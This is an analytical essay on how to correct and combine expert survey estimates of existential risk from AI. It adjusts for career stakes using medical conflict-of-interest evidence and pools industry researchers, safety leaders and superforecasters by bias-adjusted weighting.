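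Critics have also pointed to the survey's funding, which came partly from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Grace replies that such work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. Paying them makes the sample more representative. But a funder's interests could also affect the choice of questions, and O'Donovan and colleagues, who have different interests, chose a very different question.

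### Company and university researchers

In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median probability, 5%, for both the extinction question and an extremely bad long-run outcome. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, with a median of 12.75% for "extremely good", compared with 10% in academia, and 30% for "on balance good", compared with 25%.

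Equal medians can hide a real difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 30% of academics answer below 5%, 25% answer exactly 5% and 45% answer above it, while in industry 45% answer below 5%, 25% answer exactly 5% and 30% answer above it. Both medians are 5%, although the industry researchers are less worried. Comparing means or whole distributions would detect this, but Grace and colleagues report only medians for the two groups.

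Industry researchers were also 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. For example, if 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, only about 18% of respondents did. Reweighting the responses to correct for this would leave the overall median at 5%, since industry respondents and the other respondents have the same median. But that assumes the industry researchers who replied think like those who did not. If the least worried were the most likely to ignore the e-mail, the industry median is too high.

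In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Those who worked for companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But according to Karanam, about the same share of respondents in industry and academia named existential risk as their main worry. Similar shares in each sector also thought that most people do not understand the risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them.

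Company researchers were slightly more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%) and slightly less likely to name damage to the environment (0% against 2%). Although their employers have an obvious interest in the question, 43% of company researchers thought AI companies should need explicit permission to train their models on people's text and images, close to the 47% of academics who thought so.

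Many researchers, and not only companies, think the public has the wrong idea about AI risk. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about future risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of researchers answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Many of these researchers must also have given extinction a probability of 5% or more, so they may think that there are real dangers but that the public fears the wrong ones.

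### Who the surveys leave out

"Industry" includes both a researcher who builds fraud detectors for a bank and one who trains the most advanced models at OpenAI, and the two have very different stakes in public opinion about AI. Neither Grace and colleagues nor O'Donovan and colleagues report results separately for staff of the leading AI companies. If 50 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 had worked at those companies, they would have been less than 2% of the total, and their answers could hardly have moved the overall median.

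Both teams also found their participants through published papers. This excluded engineers, managers and sales staff who never publish, many of whom own shares in their employers. The surveys therefore provide the least information about the insiders with the most money at stake. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers' views will become harder to obtain as companies, which have an interest in secrecy, do more of the research.

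Surveys of researchers do not include prominent outsiders, who sign open letters instead. In October 2025, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the musician will.i.am joined leading AI scientists in signing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

A letter shows how many people signed, but not how many declined or never saw it. It also doesn't show how much the signatories disagree. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both agree with that.

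Pollsters have since asked groups of known size whether they agree with the same statement, which is more informative because it gives the share who agree. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among people who came to the Harvard event in March 2026, 93% agreed before the talk began.

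### A self-selected audience

At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk on the book's argument. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Soares and Kestin wrote the study, so Soares had a stake in showing that his own talk was persuasive.

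The median estimate was already 50% before the talk, and people who knew little about the subject started about as high as everyone else. The book's title probably attracted people who already took the danger seriously.

After the talk the median was 70%. The shift in the median overstates the change, because people chose from ranges up to 20 points wide and the median moved up one range from 40–60%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times.

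Attendees who knew the least about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and they also became more confident. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to establish that expertise protects against persuasion, and all the experts had chosen to attend. But a newcomer who has heard one side's best speaker for an hour may leave with a higher estimate and more confidence in it, without being any better at judging the evidence.

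## Applying the medical effect to the surveys

The Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies. Applying this ratio directly to an insider's estimate cannot correct it, because the result depends on how the estimate is phrased. The median AI researcher puts the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 5%, and multiplying that by 1.27 gives 6.4%. But the same estimate implies a 95% chance of avoiding these outcomes. That is the favourable claim, so one could just as well divide the 95% by 1.27, which leaves a 75% chance of safety and a 25% risk.

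The figure of 1.27 compares how many studies were favourable, so it doesn't measure how far opinions move. Suppose half of all independent reviewers recommend a drug. If their opinions are almost identical, a tiny shift will turn many of the others into supporters, but if their opinions vary widely, it takes a much bigger shift to convert the same number. To turn 1.27 into a correction, we therefore need to know what share of opinions is favourable among people without a stake and how widely opinions vary.

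### From a relative risk to a shift in log odds

Independent studies of a drug can be pictured as a bell curve running from least to most favourable, with a line beyond which readers call a study favourable. A stake moves the whole curve towards the favourable side. The conversion has three steps.

1. **Measure the shift in medicine.** If half of independent studies are favourable, the line runs through the middle of their curve. A relative risk of 1.27 raises the favourable share to 63.5%. On a normal curve, that takes a shift of 0.35 standard deviations.
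2. **Measure how widely AI researchers' answers vary.** Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median is −2.94 in log odds. If the answers follow a normal curve around that point, a wider spread gives a higher mean. A standard deviation of 1 would give a mean of about 7%, and a standard deviation of 2.4 gives about 16%, so the spread is about 2.4.
3. **Multiply the two.** Multiplying 0.345 (the unrounded shift) by 2.4 gives 0.83. Insider optimism lowers the stated risk, so the correction adds 0.83 to −2.94. The result is −2.12, or a probability of 11%.

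A shift of 0.83 multiplies the odds by 2.3. The corrected figure ranges from 8% to 14% over the medical confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37.

The assumed curve fits the survey fairly well. Its standard deviation is 23 percentage points, the same as the survey's, and the middle half of its answers spans 20 points, against 19 in the survey. But it underestimates the share of researchers who answered 10% or more, giving 38% when the actual figure was 47%, partly because so many people choose exactly 10%.

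The 11% is only an illustration. It depends on the untested assumption that a stake moves researchers' opinions about AI by the same fraction of their usual spread as it moves researchers' opinions about drugs.

### How much the assumptions matter

The size of the shift implied by a relative risk of 1.27 depends heavily on the starting share. If 70% of independent studies are favourable, the share rises to 89%, which takes a large shift because most of the remaining studies have to become favourable. If only 30% are favourable, the share rises to 38%, which takes a small shift. The table shows how an insider's 5% changes with the starting share and the choice of medical finding.

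| Medical finding | Favourable without and with a stake | Shift in standard deviations | An insider's 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA advisers' votes, relative risk 1.14 | 50% (assumed) and 57% | 0.18 | 7% |
| Efficacy results, 1.27 | 30% (assumed) and 38% | 0.22 | 8% |
| Efficacy results, 1.27 | 50% (assumed) and 64% | 0.35 | 11% |
| Efficacy results, 1.27 | 70% (assumed) and 89% | 0.70 | 22% |
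| Guidelines, reports, reviews and opinion pieces combined, 1.26 | 54% and 68% | 0.37 | 11% |
| Conclusions of studies, 1.34 | 50% (assumed) and 67% | 0.44 | 13% |
| Opinion pieces alone | 27% and 70% | 1.14 | 45% |

About half is the most reasonable starting share, given the 52% for drug trials and the 54% for guidelines and similar documents whose authors had no stake. With a starting share of 54%, the relative risk of 1.26 for those documents gives the same 11%. The 45% from opinion pieces is too uncertain to use, and shows only that the medical evidence does not rule out a very large bias.

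The correction also depends on the wording of the AI survey. When the same researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, which implies a spread of about 1.3 in log odds. With that spread, the same medical shift adds only 0.45 to the log odds and raises an insider's 5% to 8%. Both questions were reasonable, so the correction is uncertain by at least the difference between their results.

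### The gap that should have appeared

If academics have no bias and their median is 5%, the conversion also implies that the median for researchers in industry should be 0.83 lower in log odds. That is about 2.3%, or between 1.6% and 3.1% over the medical interval. Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% in both groups.

People's preference for round numbers could hide part of a gap, and so could chance. Suppose 150 industry researchers answered, and everyone whose private estimate lies between 3.5% and 7.5% writes down 5%. The typical sampling error in the industry median would be about 0.25 in log odds. If the two groups thought alike, the industry median would be 5% about 90% of the time. That would fall to 43% of the time if industry researchers' estimates were lower by half the predicted amount, and to 3% if they were lower by the full amount. The result is therefore strong evidence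 against the full gap among the researchers who replied, but weak evidence against a gap half as large.

Their answers about good outcomes are more consistent with the smaller gap. The industry medians for "extremely good" and "on balance good" outcomes were 0.27 and 0.25 higher in log odds than the academic medians. These differences are a little over half of the 0.45 that the method predicts if these answers vary about as much as those about extremely bad outcomes.

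The simplest explanation for the lack of a gap is that industry researchers answer anonymous surveys with little or no bias, since they may feel free to say things their employer would not welcome. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were slightly more likely than academics to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%), but also more likely to think the public worries too much.

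Another possibility is that academics share the stake, through industry grants and their students' job prospects. If both groups understate the risk by the same amount, their medians will match even though both need correcting. Comparing AI experts with experts from other fields is a better test. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave AI a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave it 3%. Applying the medical correction would raise the AI experts' median to 6.6%, even further above that of specialists who have no career in AI to protect. But the comparison is imprecise. The 95% interval for the AI experts, which Grace and colleagues quote, runs from 0.5% to 10%, and many of the tournament's specialists had an unusual interest in catastrophes.

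A larger panel gives similar evidence on a different subject. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts, including technical staff at leading AI companies, and found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. Economists and policy specialists have less to lose if AI disappoints, so if the other two groups shared a strong bias, their forecasts should have differed. But the forecasts were about progress and adoption, such as how many working hours AI would assist by 2030, so they can't show whether industry staff understate the danger.

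Opposing pressures, such as an employee's shares and pride in building something powerful, could also cancel out. If they do, the average answer needs no correction, whatever each person's motives. An exact balance would be a coincidence, but a rough one would be enough to hide a gap when answers vary this widely.

The industry researchers in the survey may also have had much less at stake than people at the leading AI companies. If one in ten of them had a stake comparable to the medical ones and the rest had none, the industry median would fall only from 5% to 4.6%. Company leaders may differ even more from the researchers who answered. Murphy and colleagues contrast leaders who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029 with their own panel, which on average gave only a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. This contrast suggests that a survey of industry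 researchers is a poor guide to what company leaders think. It does not show that the leaders were biased, because the panel underestimated progress on at least one test. The median panellist expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI had passed that score by September 2026.

Finally, the biased people may not have replied. Industry researchers were less likely than academics to answer the survey, and about nine in ten of those who received it did not answer. For the whole group's median to be 2.3%, the median among non-respondents would have to be about 2%. That is possible, but the invitation did not mention risk, so it is not obvious why the least worried industry researchers would have been so much less willing to answer.

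The right correction depends on which explanation is true. If industry researchers have no bias, or their biases cancel, their 5% should not be corrected. If academics share the stake, both groups' answers should be corrected upward. If the survey missed the people with the largest stakes, we can't use its industry median to work out how to correct those people's answers.

### What Field's scores add

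Field asked AI experts how far they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. The standard deviation across all respondents was 1.19. Industry professionals were more dismissive of the risk than academics by 0.30 points, or 0.25 standard deviations, which is not far below the medical effect of 0.35.

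The problem is that so few people produced those averages. Field's survey had 111 respondents, but the group sizes have to be worked out from the averages. When 14 people give whole-number scores, their average must be a whole number divided by 14. The industry score of 3.57 is 50/14, and the industry averages for the other eight statements also fit 14 people. No other group size below 28 fits all nine. The same check gives 7 safety researchers and 55 academics.

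The percentages Field reports for each occupation support these small numbers. They match 57 academics, 14 industry professionals, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, or 86 people in total. Field says 87 respondents reached the last third of the survey, so the rest probably left before giving their occupation.

With 14 people in one group and 55 in the other, the standard error of the gap is 1.19 × √(1/14 + 1/55), or 0.36 points. The 95% interval for the 0.30-point gap runs from about −0.4 to 1.0. That range includes zero, the 0.41-point gap that a medical-sized bias would produce, and gaps more than twice that size. A survey would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the medical effect.

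It would also be misleading to pick out this one statement. Seven of the nine statements bear on whether AI is dangerous or safety work is worthwhile:

| Statement | Industry | Academics | More relaxed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | Academics |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | Industry |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | Industry |
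| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | Academics |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.36 | 3.35 | Neither |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | Academics |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | Industry |

Industry professionals were more relaxed on three statements and academics on three. Averaged over all seven, the difference between the groups is almost zero. Field's survey therefore gives no real support for industry bias, though it is too small to rule that bias out.

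The gap between safety researchers and academics is much clearer, even with only 7 safety researchers. It is 1.70 points, or 1.4 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.6 to 2.2). If a career in safety research biased people as much as company money seems to bias medical researchers, that bias would account for only about a quarter of the gap. The rest would have to come from something else, such as what safety researchers know or what they believed before they entered the field.

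### Correcting safety leaders downwards

The rule that raises an insider's estimate should lower the estimates of people whose careers depend on the danger being large. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which contains the results from the Summit on Existential Security, gives a median of 25%, with the middle half of the answers between 14% and 50%.

In log odds, that middle half is 1.82 wide, so the standard deviation is about 1.35 if the distribution is normal. The medical shift of 0.345 standard deviations is therefore 0.47 in log odds. Subtracting it from the log odds of 25%, which are −1.10, gives −1.56, or 17%. Using the ends of the medical interval instead gives a range of 15% to 20%.

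This spread may be too narrow, because such a select group's answers vary less than those of experts in general. If a stake shifts people's answers in proportion to the wider variation, the right spread is the 2.4 from the survey of AI researchers, and the 25% falls to 13%. There is no good way to choose between the two spreads, so the corrected figure is about 13–17%.

The safety leaders' 25% and the researchers' 5% are 1.85 apart in log odds, and correcting for career stakes removes between a quarter and a little under half of that gap. Selection probably explains much of the rest. In the discussion below the published results, one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, and had asked them to read memos by its most central members before polling them. An organiser accepted that the group was selected, but thought many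 attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos. If the critic is right, some of the 59 answers are not independent, and correcting for career stakes does not fix that.

The attendees' other answers do not look like a simple appeal for money. They leaned slightly towards saying the field should spend less on AI systems that seize control against their developers' wishes (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to 2). Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. But they preferred advocacy and policy work, and many may do that for a living.

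The 25% also includes causes other than AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Two thirds of 25% is about 17%, so excluding other causes could lower the figure as much as correcting for stakes does. Safety leaders probably attribute more of the risk to AI than that panel does, which would make the reduction smaller.

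### How large a correction each group can bear

The same default should apply to any group whose stakes push mainly in one direction, and only direct evidence about that group should change it. Such evidence exists for researchers who publish. The lack of a gap between those in industry and those in academia makes a difference as large as the full medical shift unlikely, though a difference half that size remains plausible. Nobody has surveyed enough staff of the leading AI companies to run the same test on them, so the default still applies to them. It also applies to safety leaders and to critics who built their reputations on calling AI overhyped.

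Executives and safety staff inside companies have stakes that push their estimates of AI risk both up and down, so shifting those estimates in either direction would be a guess. The stakes are still a reason for a wider margin of error.

| Group | Correction in log odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI academics | Up by 0 to 0.4 | 5% becomes 5–7% |
| Company researchers who publish | Up by about 0.4, at most 0.8 | 5% becomes 7%, at most 11% |
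| Other staff of leading AI companies | Up by about 0.8 (0.5 to 1.2) | 5% becomes 11% (8–14%) |
| Executives, and safety staff in companies | None, but a margin of 0.8 either way | 10% becomes 5–20% |
| Safety leaders and campaigners | Down by 0.5 to 0.8 | 25% becomes 13–17% |
| Critics who call AI overhyped | Up by about 0.8 | 1% becomes 2% |

The correction brings the figures for insiders and safety leaders closer together. It would have done so even if neither group were biased, because it raises the low estimates and lowers the high ones. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence that either figure is right.

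The correction also does little to extreme estimates. Raising Yann LeCun's 0.01% by the full 0.83 gives 0.02%, and Vitalik Buterin's 10% is still more than 400 times as high. LeCun's stake would have to affect him more than eight times as strongly as the medical evidence suggests to explain that difference alone.

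## Combining the opinions into one estimate

Correcting for career stakes still leaves several estimates of AI risk: about 6% from published AI researchers, 13–17% from safety leaders, and 0.38% from superforecasters, who have no obvious stake. A method for combining them has to account for how many people answered in each group and how well that group's bias is understood.

The model is the one for a single opinion, applied to a group and measured in log odds:

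*group's average = warranted value + group bias + sampling error*

Nobody knows the group bias exactly. It has an expected size, which is the correction for the group's stake, and a margin of doubt around that size. The calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the expected bias from the group's average.
2. Square the doubt about the bias, square the sampling error, and add the two. The sum is the variance of the corrected figure.
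3. Give each group a weight of one divided by its variance.
4. Take the weighted average and convert it back to a probability. Its typical error, in log odds, is one divided by the square root of the total weight.

Surveying more AI researchers would add almost nothing to the survey by Grace and colleagues, because the doubt about the researchers' bias is much larger than the sampling error. The survey's 1,321 answers to the extinction question have a spread of about 2.4 in log odds, so the sampling error is 2.4/√1,321, or about 0.07. If the doubt about bias is 1 in log odds, the total error is √(1² + 0.07²), or 1.002. It would be 1.000 with a hundred times as many respondents and 1.06 with only 50.

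### Pooling biased evidence in medicine

Medical statisticians developed this method for combining studies of uneven quality. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) applied it to eight studies of an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. The injection stops them from producing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one study was a randomised trial, and five compared treated women with women from earlier years.

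Turner and colleagues write down the exact question they want to answer, then imagine a flawless version of each study. Internal bias is the difference between the real study and the flawless one, and external bias is any mismatch between the flawless study and the question. In surveys of AI risk, a career stake or a low response rate would cause internal bias. Asking only about extinction, when the reader also cares about permanent disempowerment, would cause external bias.

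Four assessors, who also wrote the paper, gave each bias a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. The middle of the range is the expected bias, and the width shows how uncertain they were. They had to judge each bias without considering the study's result, because otherwise they could have invented a large bias for any result that surprised them.

Before the adjustment, the pooled odds of developing the antibodies were 0.28 times as high with the injection as without it (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). After it, they were 0.25 times as high (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate barely changed, but its variance almost tripled. The adjustment had the most effect on the two studies that Britain's official appraisal had mainly relied on.

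Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, took the size of the bias from earlier collections of trials instead of assessors' opinions. They found that adding studies at high risk of bias is likely to improve precision very little, however numerous or large they are.

Jonathan Sterne, who co-wrote the paper, explains why in his slides *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses*, using the example of trials that did not properly hide which treatment the next patient would get. Such trials make treatments look better than they are, by an average of 0.47 in log odds. The bias also varies from trial to trial (a variance of 0.25) and from one medical question to another (0.06), and the average itself is uncertain (0.009). So even one enormous trial with this flaw would have a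 variance of about 0.32. An unlimited number of them would average out the differences between trials, but a variance of about 0.07 would remain. In a review of a drug for schizophrenia, allowing for this reduced the flawed trials' share of the weight from 81% to 37%.

The same limit applies to repeated surveys of AI researchers. Averaging the results of differently worded surveys can cancel out the effects of wording, but not a bias that the researchers share.

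### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a different approach, which weights experts by how well they do on a test. Along with the main questions, the experts answer "seed" questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each seed question, they usually give a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time.

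Colson and Cooke (2017) describe how the scoring works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least as badly as the expert did. In a simplified version with ten questions, ranges that each had a 90% chance of containing the truth would miss at least twice 26% of the time, but at least five times only 0.16% of the time. An expert with two misses would therefore score about 160 times as high for accuracy as one with five. Experts also get a score for informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their accuracy is below a cutoff.

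Most experts do badly on such tests. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies on subjects such as volcanoes, disease and melting ice sheets. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a conventional test of statistical accuracy, though most panels had at least one who did.

Whether the weights improve forecasts is harder to establish. In an early comparison they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used Cooke's own scoring formula and the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies. This test avoided reusing questions, but it still used Cooke's own score, and he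 has a stake in his method. Performance weights also did better on a simpler measure, in an analysis by another team that Colson and Cooke cite. The true value was closer to the performance-weighted median than to the equally weighted one in 74% of test predictions.

Good seed questions are hard to find for AI risk. Forecasts of test scores have known answers, but they are little evidence of whether AI will be dangerous. They also tend to be right or wrong together. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that one shared anomaly can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score, and the unexpectedly fast progress of AI could be one. Cooke's principle that weights should reflect demonstrated error still holds, but readers have to judge most of the errors for themselves.

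### A worked example

The example combines the three groups' medians. The correction for published researchers is 0.2 upwards, the middle of the range for academics, and the correction for safety leaders is 0.65 downwards, the middle of their range. Superforecasters need no correction for career stakes.

The amount of doubt to allow for bias is a judgement, which a reader can build up from its parts, as Turner and colleagues do. For the researchers, a reader might allow 0.7 for the effect of wording, 0.4 for the effect of their stake, and 0.6 for non-response and gaps in their expertise. The squares of these numbers add up to 1.01, so the total doubt is about 1, and the researchers' odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 2.7. The other two groups get 1.5, or a factor of 4.5, because the safety leaders are a small group whose members were already worried and the superforecasters expected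 much slower AI progress than has occurred.

| Group | Stated | Correction in log odds | Corrected | Doubt about bias | Sampling error | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | 5% | +0.2 | 6.0% | 1.0 | 0.07 | 53% |
| Safety leaders | 25% | −0.65 | 14.8% | 1.5 | 0.18 | 24% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0 | 0.38% | 1.5 | 0.27 | 23% |

To calculate the superforecasters' sampling error, we assume about 80 answers with the same spread as the researchers'. The corrected figures are −2.74, −1.75 and −5.57 in log odds. Their weighted average is −3.16, or a probability of 4.1%. The total weight is 1.86, so the typical error is 0.73 in log odds, and the 95% range runs from 1.0% to 15%.

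The 4.1% is the middle of that range in log odds. Someone who has to bet or buy insurance needs the average probability over the range, which is about 5%. The average is higher because, in probability, the values above 4.1% are further from it than the values below.

The superforecasters' figure dates from 2022 and is only an illustration. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 summary doesn't provide a newer one, because its medians for the risk of an AI catastrophe come from experts, not superforecasters.

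### Changing the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.1% | 1.0–15% |
| No corrections for stakes | 4.2% | 1.0–16% |
| The full medical shift of 0.83 for researchers (up) and safety leaders (down) | 5.4% | 1.3–19% |
| Researchers' median of 10% for losing control of AI, in place of 5% | 5.9% | 1.5–21% |
| Superforecasters at 1.5%, their rough figure if human-level AI arrives by 2070 | 5.5% | 1.4–20% |
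| The same doubt, 1.5, for every group | 3.4% | 0.6–16% |
| Safety leaders left out | 2.7% | 0.5–12% |
| Superforecasters left out | 8.0% | 1.7–31% |
| An extra error of 1 that all three groups share | 4.1% | 0.4–32% |

The corrections for stakes hardly affect the result, because they raise one group's estimate and lower another's. The choice of whom to include matters much more. The range depends most on the error that all three groups share. They could all be wrong in the same direction, for example because nobody has experience of an event like this, and averaging their estimates would not reveal it. Turner and colleagues warn that treating related biases as independent makes the final range too narrow.

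The groups also disagree a little more than their margins of doubt would explain. After correction, the safety leaders and the superforecasters are 3.8 apart in log odds, so at least one group must be wrong by 1.9 or more. Turner and colleagues' method can estimate this extra disagreement and add it to every group's variance. The combined estimate is then 3.7%, with a range of 0.5% to 22%, though three groups are too few to estimate the extra disagreement well.

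Averaging the corrected probabilities instead of the log odds, with the same weights, would give 6.8%. Averaging probabilities makes sense for a reader who thinks one group is right but doesn't know which. Averaging log odds makes sense if each group's estimate is a noisy measurement of the same value, but it gives very small probabilities a large influence. If the superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 0.38%, the log-odds average would have fallen from 4.1% to 1.8%, even though people find it hard to tell such small probabilities apart.

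### Questions that do not belong in the same average

The three groups answered different questions. The researchers' question set no date, the safety leaders' question included causes other than AI, and the superforecasters' question left out disempowerment. The questions overlap enough that we can treat the differences as external bias. For instance, if the superforecasters thought disempowerment without extinction was as likely as extinction, their figure would double and the combined estimate would rise to 4.7%.

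Other figures differ too much to combine. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people. Such a catastrophe might not end humanity, and AI could permanently take control without killing that many, so neither outcome includes the other. The panel's figures also depend on how fast AI progresses. The 3% figure is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their main worry, not a probability.

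### Adding a famous outsider

A single outsider's opinion keeps its full scatter because there are no other answers to average it with. If the scatter is 3, somewhat more than the researchers' 2.4, and the uncertainty about bias is 1.5, the variance is 3² + 1.5² = 11.25. The opinion then gets less than 5% of the total weight.

Adding Vitalik Buterin's estimate of 10% would raise the combined estimate from 4.1% to 4.2%. The table shows how the combined estimate changes with more extreme outsiders, and with outsiders who have partly copied their opinion. In the last column, the outsider relies on some of the safety leaders' arguments and so shares half the variance of their bias.

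| Outsider's estimate | Result if the opinion is independent | Result if it is partly copied |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 5.7% | 4.8% |

Even a celebrity who is 99% sure of doom changes the combined estimate by less than 2 percentage points. In a plain average of the four stated probabilities, that celebrity would raise the estimate from 10% to 32%. If an outsider only repeated what safety leaders say, with some added errors, the correct weight for the outsider's opinion would be zero.

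### Common errors and their direction

Readers who correct only the side they disagree with push the result towards what they already believed. Using the full medical shift for both sides gives 5.4%. A sceptic who corrects only the safety leaders' opinions gets 3.5%, while a worried reader who corrects only the researchers' opinions gets 6.5%. Each can defend the correction they made, so the missing one is hard to notice. The best protection is the rule Turner and colleagues set for their assessors, which was to decide the size of the bias without regard to the answer.

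Discounting an opinion twice for the same bias overcorrects it. The medical ratios compare people who have a stake with people who don't, so they already include any effect of companies choosing people who agree with them. Lowering the safety leaders' 25% because of their careers, and again because worried people choose such careers, counts part of the bias twice. Two shifts of 0.65 would take the 25% down to 8%. Shifting the group's answer and also giving it less weight isn't a double discount, because the shift removes the expected bias and the lower weight reflects doubt about its size.

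When many people follow the same argument, counting their opinions as independent pushes the estimate towards whichever argument has spread furthest and makes the range too narrow. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r* with each other, their average is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. A hundred commentators whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones. Turner and colleagues had a similar problem when three of their original studies turned out to share one comparison group, and they kept only one of the three.

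Treating a speaker's motive as a refutation moves the estimate away from what the speaker said. If a company would call its model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it is not, the company's statement is weak evidence, but it still raises a 50% belief that the model is safe to 54%. The statement would be evidence of danger only if the company were more likely to make it when the model is dangerous than when it is safe.

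### How people react to a disclosed conflict

People do not correct for stakes consistently on their own, even when told about them. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this with doctors in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), 269 specialists in internal medicine read summaries of trials of three made-up drugs, with the rigour of the trials varied at random. The doctors were less willing to believe and act on a trial's findings if a drug company had funded it, whatever its quality. This concerned Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought that rigour, not funding, should be a main determinant of a trial's credibility, the Petrie-Flom Center (2012) reports.

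The doctors were reasonable to apply some discount to company-funded trials, even those that looked sound, because the Cochrane review found that company-sponsored studies were more often favourable but no less rigorous on paper. The review doesn't show whether their discount was the right size, and other doctors apply none. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing company funding made no difference to how reliable or relevant they thought a trial was. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence.

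Disclosure can also change the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, argue that advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel freer to exaggerate, and have a reason to exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Their experiment used jars of coins. Some students examined a jar closely and advised others, who saw it only briefly from a distance and had to estimate its value. The estimators earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results:

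| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of estimators' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' answers grew by only about $2.50, an increase that chance could explain. Students tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to offset that, which is the only reason the average estimate after disclosure was almost exactly right. Individual estimates varied more after disclosure and were further from the true values.

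A second experiment, with 261 people and the sale prices of local houses, avoided this problem. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. This time estimators did discount the advice significantly when they knew of the conflict.

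Most of these people were strangers with a few dollars at stake, and a scientist with a public reputation may behave differently. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some experiments find disclosure works, but they argue that it does so mainly when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. The safest conclusion is that a researcher's reassuring estimate needs the same correction whether or not they mention their shares first.

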